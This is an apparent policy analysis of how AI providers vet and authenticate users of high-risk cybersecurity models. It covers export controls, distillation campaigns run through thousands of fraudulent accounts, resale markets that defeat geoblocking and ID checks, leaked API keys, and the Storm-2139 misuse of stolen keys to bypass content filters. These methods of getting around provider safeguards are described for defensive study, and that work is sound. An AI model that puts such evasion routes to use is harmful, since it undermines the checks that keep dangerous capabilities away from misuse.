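The shutdown is much weaker evidence about identity checks in general. No impostor fooled a check, because most users were never checked. Anthropic had only hours to sort the users of a mass-market service by a fact it had never collected. In a program that takes two days to review each applicant, it could ask for proof of citizenship or residency and refuse anyone who didn't provide it, though this would be slow and would exclude many skilled defenders for a reason only loosely connected with misuse. A provider would still have difficulty reaching the people behind an organization's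 API key, whatever fact about them it wanted to verify.

### From nationality to employer

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that removed the Mythos 5 license requirement for organizations on an attached list "and their foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's own foreign employees were also exempt. Their exemption mattered for safety because Rozenshtein had warned that excluding foreign researchers could keep out some of the people needed to fix the model.

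Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. An Indian analyst at one of them could now use Mythos without a license. Trust rested on the employer, so the analyst would lose the exemption by moving to a company that wasn't on the list, even though their nationality, skill and honesty hadn't changed.

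Nationality still mattered at the level of the company. The organizations Semafor described were American, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international Glasswing partners at the end of June. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list at any time. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios noted that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns. The letter therefore suggests that officials found employers easier to work with than individuals, but it is poor evidence that they had a reliable way to decide which employers deserved trust.

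The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place. An exemption for listed employers would have done little for a product that anyone could buy. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic also added a safety classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier screens requests regardless of who sends them, so it fits the jailbreak problem better than the nationality rule did.

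### Is access to a model an export?

The order also raised a legal question that affects any future attempt to control access by nationality. Export controls cover only exports, and letting a person send prompts to a model and read its answers may not count as an export.

Commerce relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Even if a model qualifies under both, Commerce has to show that giving someone access to it amounts to an export.

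Critics note that the user never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, which stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown cites three Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, to support the view that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would seem unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

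Commerce could answer that access lets people copy the model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If the chance of laborious copying doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a chatbot's answers one.

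Rozenshtein suggests a more promising argument for the government. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for attack software, might qualify. The user plainly receives those answers. But this argument supports controlling dangerous answers, whereas the letter covered all access to the models it named. To justify the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disagreed about. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether other public models had the same capability.

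The critics have the stronger case on ordinary use, such as asking for a recipe or a contract. The government's case gets stronger as the answers become more dangerous, and it is probably strongest for a model with fewer safeguards, like Mythos.

A court could have decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the government on June 23, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion had a contract to use Fable 5 and was working with developers in Canada to build it into products that draft and manage legal cases. It argued that no existing export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, and that the order went beyond what Congress had authorized.

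A week later the government withdrew the order. Legion dropped its suit and the case was dismissed, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's lawyers. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore set no precedent on whether access is an export. At the July hearing, Kessler said that BIS still had "tools at our disposal" to limit how widely companies distribute their models. If BIS sends another such letter, a provider that trusts individuals will need to know each person's citizenship and residency, or turn the model off for everyone again.

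## Can an account carry trust when it can be shared or resold?

When a provider decides to trust a person or a company, it usually records the decision on an account. An account is the provider's record of a customer, including one or more ways to sign in, usually a payment method, and a history of the customer's purchases and requests.

An account is the easiest thing to approve because the provider created it and already controls it. After vetting, the provider only has to change a setting to give it elevated access. But the account's record covers only the past, and a new request shows only that the sender has working credentials, so the account is the weakest evidence of who is using it.

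Accounts and users do not always match one to one. Colleagues may share a login, so that one account has several users. One party may run many accounts and appear to the provider as many small customers. A customer may also pass its access on to its own customers, whom the provider has never checked.

### Colleagues who share a login

People usually share logins for innocent reasons, such as saving the price of a second subscription or covering for someone on holiday. The access programs forbid some of this. Anthropic says an individual's grant covers only that person, and OpenAI bans customers from sharing Daybreak access with third parties.

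Anthropic's limits on the number of users may encourage account sharing. If an organization with Red Team Access exceeds its 75 seats, all its workspaces lose the elevated access until the organization is back within the limit. A manager with 78 testers could avoid this by having a few of them share a login, which would presumably count as one seat.

If one of those testers then misused the model, Anthropic's records would not show which one was responsible. A tester who left the firm could also keep signing in until somebody changed the password. A provider can look for warning signs, such as sign-ins from two cities within an hour, but an employee who travels or leaves an automated program running at the office can produce the same pattern.

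Sharing an account does less damage when everyone involved already has permission, as on Anthropic's Team plan. Someone who borrows a colleague's login there gains no new access. The only loss is that the provider can't tell which colleague did what.

### Campaigns run through thousands of accounts

The best evidence on accounts run in bulk comes from distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the developers got around this by using proxy services, which hold accounts elsewhere and forward other people's requests. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

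| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that linked the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Technical details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them; timing that matched MiniMax's public product plans |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Technical details of the requests that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing; details that led to specific researchers |

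These figures average about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Usage per account varied widely, since Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, but many of the accounts and prompts probably looked ordinary by themselves. Anthropic gives the example of a request for careful, expert data analysis, which became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic therefore had to compare accounts with each other, and it got some help from other companies that had seen the same activity on their own platforms.

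New accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned, so it also built tools to detect coordinated activity and shared technical clues with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It tightened verification for educational accounts, startups and security research programs, which it said were the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. If special treatment for security researchers already attracts impostors, giving those researchers elevated access probably will too.

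In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers of distillation attacks and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign.

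All of these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports the export controls that restrict them. Clues that lead to particular researchers make its account plausible, but outsiders can't check those clues.

OpenAI and Google have described similar problems in less detail. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through outside services that hid where the requests came from. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI's efforts to block distillation had apparently not ended it. The same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy the reasoning of Google's Gemini model in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognized the attack in real time. It also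 pointed out that someone can now copy a model through ordinary paid access, without breaking into the company that made it.

In a follow-up report, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that criminals and state-linked hackers were also pooling accounts and registering them in bulk. This gave them anonymity, free trials and a supply of replacements for banned accounts. The problem therefore extends beyond companies that want to copy a model.

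Still, distillation is an imperfect guide to the misuse of elevated access. Someone copying a model needs a huge number of answers, and that volume exposes the campaign. Someone who wants one working exploit may need only one approved account for an afternoon, and tools that look for thousands of similar requests would probably miss them. Identity checks make 20,000 accounts hard to obtain, especially under OpenAI's rule that each person can verify only one, but they do little to stop the owner of an approved account from lending or selling it.

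### The resale market

Qian argues in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that the proxy networks belong to a much larger market than Anthropic suggested when it described them mainly as a tool of Chinese AI developers. This market operates quite openly and sells access to students, professors and programmers for as little as a tenth of the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they split one flat-rate subscription among several customers, and partly because some of their accounts come from free credits or stolen cards. They may also sell records of customers' conversations as training data, though Qian couldn't verify how often this happens.

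If Qian is right, the 20,000 accounts in one network didn't all serve one party. Anthropic says the network mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. An account in such a network might be used for a student's homework and a developer's training questions on the same day, so its history wouldn't accurately describe either person.

Sellers also offer whole accounts on Chinese shopping sites, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*. Anthropic bans accounts that it suspects people in China control, and since April 2026 it has required some users to show a photo ID and take a live selfie. Qian reports that middlemen have responded by recruiting people in lower-income countries to pass identity checks for accounts that others will use. Even a perfect identity check would approve such an account, because the person and the document are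 genuine. Qian relied partly on informal conversations, and it isn't clear how common the practice is.

When access is resold, the provider sees the reseller's network address and account but very little about the real user. Qian estimates that the market can set up a replacement within hours of a ban.

Some end users may not know whose model they are using. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese developers sent their own customers' prompts to Claude through fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's answers as their own. Anthropic said this exposed sensitive military and government data. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxy services that found many substituted other models for the ones they advertised. One service's "Gemini 2.5" scored 37% on a medical test, while the real model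 scored about 84%. A defender who bought resold access to a cybersecurity model could therefore expose a client's secrets to an unknown reseller and receive a weaker model than advertised.

Providers can act against resellers, and Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the US government already has the tools to pursue them too.

### When a customer may pass access on

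A company that secretly resells access is breaking the rules, but many honest companies want to use a model on behalf of their customers. A security firm might want to test a client's network or sell a program that scans code. OpenAI and Anthropic both treat use on behalf of customers as a separate permission.

OpenAI's standard Daybreak approval covers internal use only. Customers may not resell the access, forward outsiders' requests or build it into a product for outsiders. In June 2026, OpenAI wanted customers to reserve a whole organization or workspace for internal security work. By November, a company that also served the public could keep one organization if it switched Daybreak on only for internal users and projects. This is more convenient, but separating internal from public use now depends on an administrator choosing the right settings.

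OpenAI serves outside customers through a partner program, which it expanded in August (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). Partners can either build approved capabilities into a product with limited functions and selected outputs, or sell a service in which their own trained staff operate the model. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* reports that customers benefit from the model while direct access stays with the partner.

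Anthropic divides the possibilities more finely:

| Type of use | Who directs the model | What outside customers get | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The organization's staff | Nothing, because the work is on the organization's own systems | Included in every tier |
| Managed service | The organization's staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
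| Constrained product | The product's built-in instructions | Results, but not the model's raw output | Open for Defense Access only, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Possibly the customers themselves | Possibly the model's raw output | Not available |

Each service or product needs its own approval, and a company officer must sign off on it. In October, Anthropic was accepting applications only for managed services, so it has opened the program to products gradually, starting with the least risky.

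With Red Team Access alone, testers at the 40-person security firm from the earlier example could use Claude to attack the firm's own systems. They couldn't use it on a client's systems until Anthropic approved the firm's testing as a managed service, which Anthropic aims to do in about a week. By contrast, an independent researcher who looks for flaws under a company's public bug bounty rules counts as an internal user, even though the systems belong to somebody else. OpenAI's rules are less clear for the firm, because they allow testing of other people's systems with explicit authorization but also list managed services under the partner program.

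Anthropic's categories make sense as a way to keep the original vetting relevant. In a managed service, the people using the model still work for the company that Anthropic checked. But the customer can become the real user in an unconstrained product, and the checks on the company provide almost no information about that customer.

Constrained products fall in between. A customer who can't write prompts can't ask for a working exploit, but might upload stolen code to a scanner and receive a list of the code's weaknesses. Anthropic limits what such a customer could obtain by allowing only Defense Access. The company selling the product still has to check who its customers are and whether they own the code.

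Both providers struggle to enforce these distinctions, because a request typed by an employee and one forwarded for a stranger can come from the same approved workspace. Anthropic generally requires program members to let it retain their data, so it may notice if their work changes. It can also remove a company that serves customers without permission, though the threat of removal should deter an established firm more than a reseller that can open another account.

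### Identifiers for a customer's users

Outside the elevated-access programs, businesses routinely let their customers use a model through a website or app. If one of those customers asks for something dangerous, the provider may see only the business's account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that the business add a "safety identifier", a string of characters unique to one user, to each request.

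OpenAI suggests making the string by hashing the user's name or email address. Hashing scrambles the input in a way that is hard to reverse, and the same input always produces the same output, so the business can send OpenAI the same string each time a customer returns without sending the name or address itself. If a visitor hasn't logged in, the business can send an identifier for that session.

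A separate identifier for each user lets OpenAI group that user's requests, including when an attacker splits an operation across several of them. It also lets OpenAI block one identifier instead of a whole business. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that OpenAI may first delay a suspicious user's answers while it runs further checks. If it is highly confident that the user has broken its policies, it blocks the identifier from its models, and it currently cannot reverse the block. OpenAI says it may use these measures against suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

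If a business doesn't send identifiers for its users, OpenAI can act only against the business. When the business's account repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI warns it by email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the business's access to GPT-5, the model for which it introduced these checks. Honest businesses therefore have a good reason to send identifiers, although OpenAI doesn't require them.

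What OpenAI can learn from the identifier is limited:

- It doesn't learn the user's name from the string. Hashing isn't perfect protection, however, because anyone who already has an email address can hash it in the same way and look for a match.

- It can't be sure that one string means one person. The business may have checked a government ID, or it may have accepted any email address. Two people who share a login with the business will also share an identifier.

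- It can't reliably recognize the same person at two businesses, which may hash different details or use different methods.

- It can't tell whether the business is honest. A reseller could send a new identifier with every request, or the same one for all its customers.

A blocked user might also open a new account with the business and get a new identifier. OpenAI leaves it to the business to prevent this, but can still cut off the whole business after repeated violations.

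An intermediary adds another layer between the user and the model provider. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, uses the developer's identifier for a user to create a new hashed identity when a model provider requires one. If the developer doesn't supply an identifier, all of that developer's users share one identity, and a block on one user can affect them all. The model provider relies on OpenRouter, which relies on the developer, who may know only the user's email address.

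Safety identifiers are therefore useful when a trustworthy business has a few bad customers. They could also help inside an approved company. If the example firm gave each tester one, OpenAI could tell the testers' requests apart without knowing their names. But the contractor who copied the scanner's key could have attached any identifier to the weekend requests, including a tester's.

### What an account's history is worth

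A provider that can't see who is typing might look at how the account has behaved. Two years of malware analysis, with steady payments and no violations, is evidence that a passport can't provide. Such a record takes time to build and relates directly to the work that elevated access is for. It could also help an independent researcher who has no employer to vouch for them. A newly registered account in a reseller's network has no such record, so even a waiting period would raise the reseller's costs.

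An account keeps its history when its user changes, so whoever takes it over, with or without the owner's consent, also takes over its reputation. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, describes criminals who hijack AI accounts and resell access. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against account theft, but the problem follows from how accounts work. If providers gave more access to accounts with good histories, those accounts would become more valuable to buyers and thieves.

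A provider may notice that an account has changed hands if the new user behaves differently. A sudden move from malware analysis to attacking live systems, along with a new country and a new payment card, would justify a closer look. But an honest firm's behavior also changes when it hires new testers, wins a client abroad or takes on a new kind of work. Anthropic noticed that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release, but plenty of ordinary developers also switch quickly when a better model appears. A careful buyer would also keep to the old owner's habits for a while to avoid notice.

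An account's history is probably more useful for deciding when to check the account again than for deciding whether to trust it initially. After an unusual change, a provider could suspend only the elevated access and ask the approved person to take another live selfie. This would catch most thieves and many buyers, but not an owner who was willing to pass the new check and hand the account back.

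## Can an API key or a device carry trust?

An account's history is useful only if the provider can tell that a new request comes from the same customer, which it does by checking a credential. An API key is a poor carrier of trust because a stolen copy works just like the original. Cloud companies have developed better ways to identify software, and AI providers are starting to require them. Physical devices also make it much harder to break into an account remotely. But these methods identify a program or a device, so the provider still has to infer who is using it and why.

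### Why an API key works for anyone who has it

An API key is a bearer credential because the provider requires nothing else to grant access. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes the company's keys as static secrets, meaning the same string works until it expires or somebody disables it.

Some keys have an owner. A personal key at Anthropic acts as the employee who holds it, and a service account key acts as a service account, a named identity for a piece of software. Anthropic's older workspace keys aren't tied to either, and they keep working after the employee who created them leaves. Keys with owners make the provider's log more informative, but not necessarily more accurate. If the security firm's scanner had used a service account key, the log would have attributed the contractor's weekend requests to the scanner.

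Cloud companies had this problem long before AI companies did, and they now advise against stored keys for most software. Amazon Web Services recommends temporary credentials, which a program receives by taking on a role with set permissions. Google Cloud recommends attaching an identity to the machine where a program runs, or using workload identity federation for programs that run elsewhere. Microsoft tells customers to move production software from keys to Entra ID, its identity service, and repeated that advice in its *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a court filing about stolen keys. It also said in the filing that keys are still the default on most services in Azure, its cloud. Keys are easier to set up, which is probably why so many programs still use them.

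### How often keys leak

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched September 2025 copies of the home pages of about 10 million websites for working keys. They looked for strings in the format of a known service's keys, then sent each one to that service with a harmless request, such as asking which account it belonged to. If the service accepted the string, the key was live. The services answered even though the researchers had no connection with the keys' owners.

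Researchers checked 10 million sites and confirmed 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI. That is a small number for so many sites, but it is a minimum, since they skipped inner pages and hundreds of other credential types. They didn't measure how many of the keys criminals had found, or whether any of the keys belonged to an account with elevated access.

The exposures lasted an average of 12 months. Many owners probably didn't know about them. Of the keys in JavaScript (the code that runs in a visitor's browser), 62% appeared only in the files that software tools generate when a developer publishes a site, so a developer who checked the original source code would have missed them. After the researchers emailed the owners, about half of the exposed credentials disappeared within two weeks.

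Leaks in published source code are much more common. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming figures. By its own count, code changes on GitHub grew by 43%, so leaks per change fell slightly. Leaked secrets for AI services grew faster than code changes, rising by 81% to about 1.28 million, although this figure covers supporting services as well as the models themselves.

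Owners are also slow to disable leaked secrets. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022, and more than 64% of them still worked in January 2026. Scanning code wouldn't catch every leak. About 28% of the incidents GitGuardian studied began outside code, in tools such as Slack, where employees often paste keys while trying to fix urgent problems.

### The Storm-2139 case

Microsoft alleges in a federal lawsuit in Virginia that a group of outsiders it calls Storm-2139 used stolen keys to get into an AI service that vets its customers. Microsoft first sued under seal in December 2024 and filed an amended complaint on February 27, 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025).

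Microsoft says it discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' API keys to generate images that its rules prohibit. It concluded that a group had stolen keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft didn't know exactly how the group had obtained all of them, but it noted that criminals run programs that search code for keys, and that even keys in secure storage can leak in a data breach.

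The group then allegedly used the keys to run a service for other people. A program called de3u gave users a simple screen for requesting images from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. A second program, running on a server, forwarded each request to Azure with a stolen key and returned the image, so users didn't have to steal a key or write any code. Microsoft alleges that they made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. It named four suppliers of the tools and keys, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

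At the time, Microsoft limited its Azure OpenAI service to customers who met eligibility criteria, and let only specially approved ones take full control of the content filters. Its checks on the companies whose keys were stolen may have been accurate, but they provided no information about the people using those keys. The stolen keys don't explain everything, though, because Microsoft also accuses the group of using technical tricks to get around its filters.

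The case involved images and began before OpenAI and Anthropic launched their cybersecurity programs. But a stolen key to a workspace with reduced cyber refusals would work the same way, and the thief wouldn't need tricks to get past safeguards the provider had already relaxed.

### How workload identity federation works

Workload identity federation removes the stored key. The program shows where it is running, and an identity provider the customer already uses confirms its identity. This provider might be the cloud platform that runs the program or a company-wide sign-in service such as Entra ID. Anthropic made federation generally available in June 2026 and introduced service accounts alongside it, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026).

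An administrator first tells Anthropic which identity provider to trust and creates a service account for the program. The administrator then writes a rule connecting them, for example that a program called "nightly-scanner" in the firm's production system may act as the scanner's service account. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes what happens when the program runs:

1. The identity provider gives the program a signed token, which is a short statement of who issued it and which program it describes.
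2. The program sends this identity token to Anthropic and specifies the rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature with the identity provider's public key, which reveals any forgery or alteration. It then checks that the details in the token match the rule.
4. If they match, Anthropic returns a short-lived access token that acts as the service account.
5. The program sends the access token with its requests, and Anthropic's software normally gets a new one before it expires.

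The access token is still a bearer credential, so anyone who copies it can use it until it expires. The identity token is harder to misuse. By default, Anthropic accepts each one only once if it has a serial number, so a thief who copies it after the program has used it can't use it again.

Anthropic warns that federation is only as strong as the identity provider. If the firm stores a permanent cloud password that can produce identity tokens, a thief can steal the password instead of an API key. Administrators can also admit too many programs by writing a rule that is too broad. For example, a rule meant for one nightly job that accepts any program whose name starts with "nightly-" would also admit every other job with that prefix.

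Anthropic's software uses a stored API key instead of federation if it finds both. A firm could therefore set up federation correctly but keep running on an old key without noticing. To prevent this, Anthropic tells customers to check which credential the program is using, remove the key from every place that supplies it, and then delete it.

Federation would have stopped the contractor in the earlier example from copying the scanner's key and using it from home, because there would have been no key. But the contractor was repairing the scanner and could have added instructions for it to examine another company's systems. The requests would then have come from the right program in the right place, so Anthropic would have accepted the token. The firm could still have investigated more easily if it kept a history of changes to the scanner's code.

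### A year, seven days or ten minutes

A credential's lifetime limits how long a thief can use it. Suppose it leaks at a random point in its life and nobody disables it. If its lifetime is L and the thief first tries it at time d after the leak, the chance that it still works is 1 − d/L, or zero if d is longer than L.

| Lifetime | Average time left when it leaks | Chance it works an hour later | A day later | 30 days later |
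|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 months | More than 99% | More than 99% | 92% |
| Seven days | 3.5 days | 99% | 86% | 0% |
| Ten minutes | 5 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A seven-day limit helps most when a key is exposed long before a thief finds it. The average website in the study by Demir and colleagues exposed its key for a year, and a seven-day key found halfway through that year would usually have expired. The limit helps much less against someone who steals a key on purpose and uses it promptly. If the contractor copied a seven-day key on Friday and tried it on Saturday, it would probably still work.

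Replacing a key often also doesn't stop it from leaking. If a developer's tools put the key into a public web page every time they publish the site, they will put the new key there too, and a thief can copy it again.

Ten-minute tokens are a much bigger improvement. A thief can send many requests in ten minutes, but to continue, they must keep stealing tokens, which usually means staying inside the customer's systems. Attackers do get inside. GitGuardian studied 6,943 machines infected in a malware campaign called Shai-Hulud 2 and found 33,185 different secrets on them. About 59% of the machines were servers that automatically build and test software, a common use for federation. Malware on such a server could request new tokens while it was running, but the tokens it had already sent to the attacker would soon expire.

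Anthropic's setup guide fills in an access token lifetime of ten minutes. Rules created through the API default to an hour, and the maximum is a day. Anthropic also limits an access token to twice the time remaining on the identity token, so an identity token with four minutes left produces an access token that lasts at most eight minutes. By contrast, customers can set ordinary API keys never to expire, unless their organization has set a maximum lifetime.

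### What Anthropic and OpenAI require of software

Anthropic is phasing out API keys in its Cyber Verification Program. Until December 15, 2026, organizations in the Defense Access tier may use keys that expire within seven days. Anthropic will stop allowing static keys for this tier on that date, and it recommends that customers move to workload identity federation now.

Anthropic's instructions for Red Team Access are inconsistent. An organization that applies must declare that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days, which implies that it is allowed to have them. But in the setup steps for its developer console, Anthropic tells administrators that Red Team Access and Specialized Access "need API keys turned off". The first rule may apply to keys in the rest of the organization and the second to the workspace that has the grant, but Anthropic doesn't explain this.

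The stricter reading is more likely, because if Anthropic allowed seven-day keys for Red Team Access, it would have tougher rules for defensive work than for writing exploits after December 15. The console also keeps a workspace inactive until it meets the requirements, so a firm that relied on seven-day keys might not have working access. An applicant should confirm the rule with Anthropic and plan to work without keys.

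OpenAI still uses API keys for Daybreak but restricts where some of them work. For API access to GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default requires IP allowlisting, the registration of network addresses mentioned earlier. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity risk and the older GPT-5.6 Cyber only "High", which may be why the rule names the newer model. "By default" suggests OpenAI makes exceptions, but it doesn't describe them.

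An allowlist would stop most thieves who find a key on a website, because their requests would come from the wrong network. Storm-2139's server would also have been on the wrong network. But an allowlist doesn't distinguish between people who use the same network. It would admit a dishonest employee, malware on an office computer, or a contractor connected through the company's private network. It may also admit strangers if the company sends its traffic through a shared address at a cloud provider. Employees who work from home must route their requests through the company, which is inconvenient but lets the company record those requests.

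Federation limits how long a stolen credential works and an allowlist limits where it works, so a customer can use both. Anthropic offers optional allowlisting and recommends combining it with federation.

The allowlist applies to the API, but an employee can also use GPT-6 Cyber through Codex by signing in with a ChatGPT account. OpenAI requires single sign-on wherever an organization uses Daybreak Red, so employees sign in through their company's system instead of using a separate OpenAI password. How secure this is depends on how the company verifies employees' identities when they sign in. The best method currently available to most companies is a hardware security key.

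### How a hardware security key works

Hardware security keys use FIDO2, a sign-in standard from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group. When a user registers one with a service, the device creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key, and sends the public one to the service. At each sign-in, the service sends a new random message, which the device signs with the private key, usually after the user touches the device or enters a PIN. The service then checks the signature with the public key.

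An eavesdropper gets nothing reusable from this exchange, because the next message will be different. A fake login page doesn't work either, because the signature includes the address of the site that requested it, and the real service rejects a signature made for another address. This makes a hardware key much better than an API key, which a program has to reveal with every use.

A hardware key protects only the sign-in. The service then gives the user's browser a session token so the user doesn't have to touch the key for every question. This token is usually a bearer credential, and malware on the computer may be able to copy it. OpenAI reduces this risk with Advanced Account Security, a set of stricter protections for personal ChatGPT accounts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), it shortens sessions, alerts users to new logins and lets them review the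 devices they are signed in on.

### How OpenAI checks the device

Many people now sign in with passkeys, which use the same kind of key pair. A phone or password manager can store a passkey and often copies it to the owner's other devices through the cloud, so a thief who breaks into the owner's cloud account might get a copy. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have at least one passkey that stays on a physical security key.

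A service can't tell from a public key where the private key is stored, because software can create a key pair that looks the same. OpenAI therefore relies on attestation, which FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Key Attestation* (2015) defines as a device's ability to give a remote service cryptographic proof of its model. The manufacturer puts a separate attestation key inside the device. During registration, the device signs the new public key with this attestation key and sends the signature and its model number to the service.

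The service checks the signature and traces the manufacturer's certificate back to one it already trusts, as FIDO Alliance's *The Truth About Attestation* explains. It can then look up the model number in a database of each model's security features and certifications. The service can use this information to accept only known and trusted models, according to *WebAuthn Attestation and Authenticator Metadata*, a guide from the hardware key maker Yubico. The check establishes what kind of device the user has, but not who bought it or who is holding it.

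OpenAI requires a security key model with current FIDO2 certification and a private key that nobody can export. OpenAI must also be able to verify the device's attestation when the user registers it. It lists two FIDO2 keys, the TrustKey T110 and T120, as currently ineligible without saying why, so certification alone may not be enough. A passkey on a phone or laptop doesn't qualify, even if it never leaves that device.

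OpenAI tightened the rule during 2026, and the deadline moved. On April 30, OpenAI announced that individuals using its most capable cybersecurity models would need Advanced Account Security from June 1, which they could set up with software passkeys. It then decided to require a hardware-backed passkey. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that existing members would need one from September 1 to keep their access, and Yubico (2026) announced on that date that the requirement had taken effect for all members. But OpenAI's help pages later listed October 1 as the deadline for existing individual users. OpenAI may have applied the rule to new applicants first, or given everyone another month.

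Users must also have a second sign-in method, which can be another hardware key or an ordinary passkey. OpenAI asks users to select the hardware key they will use for Daybreak in a separate step, which suggests it may ask for that key before allowing elevated access. It doesn't explain on its help pages whether someone who signs in with an ordinary passkey can use Daybreak without the hardware key. If they can, a thief could avoid the hardware key by stealing the passkey, so the account is only as secure as the passkey.

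The devices also cost money and take effort to manage. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that companies have to ship keys to employees and replace lost ones, and that some keys don't fit every phone. A user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff can't restore the usual ways of signing in.

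OpenAI verifies the exact model of key that an independent researcher uses for Daybreak Blue, but at least in April it let organizations declare, without proving it, that their employees used phishing-resistant sign-in, meaning a method, such as a hardware key, that a fake login page can't capture. Anthropic already asks for the same declaration for Red Team Access and will extend it to Defense Access on December 15.

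### Managed computers

Even when a hardware key works perfectly, malware on the computer can read the session token or send requests from the browser once the owner has signed in, so some companies also check the computer before they let an employee sign in.

A company manages a computer by installing software that enforces security settings, such as disk encryption and regular updates. The software reports whether the computer meets the company's rules, and the sign-in system can block the computer if it doesn't. The report is evidence of the computer's condition. It helps mainly against malware and theft, and doesn't prevent an employee from using a fully updated laptop to attack somebody.

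For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires organization-controlled devices and controls on their outgoing network connections. For Specialized Access, it also requires managed devices with malware protection. The organization declares that it meets these conditions, and Anthropic's help page doesn't describe any direct check of each computer. If an administrator exempted a laptop, Anthropic might never find out.

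Individuals have no employer to manage their computers. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI considers "device health" among other signals when it verifies an individual for trusted access, but OpenAI doesn't publish what it measures or how much device health counts. A device check during the application also goes out of date quickly, because the user might install malware the next day.

### Attested apps

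A provider may also want to know which app is sending a request. If a company puts an API key inside a phone app, a skilled user who downloads the app can extract the key. Anthropic's *App Attest for iOS and macOS apps* describes a way to avoid this.

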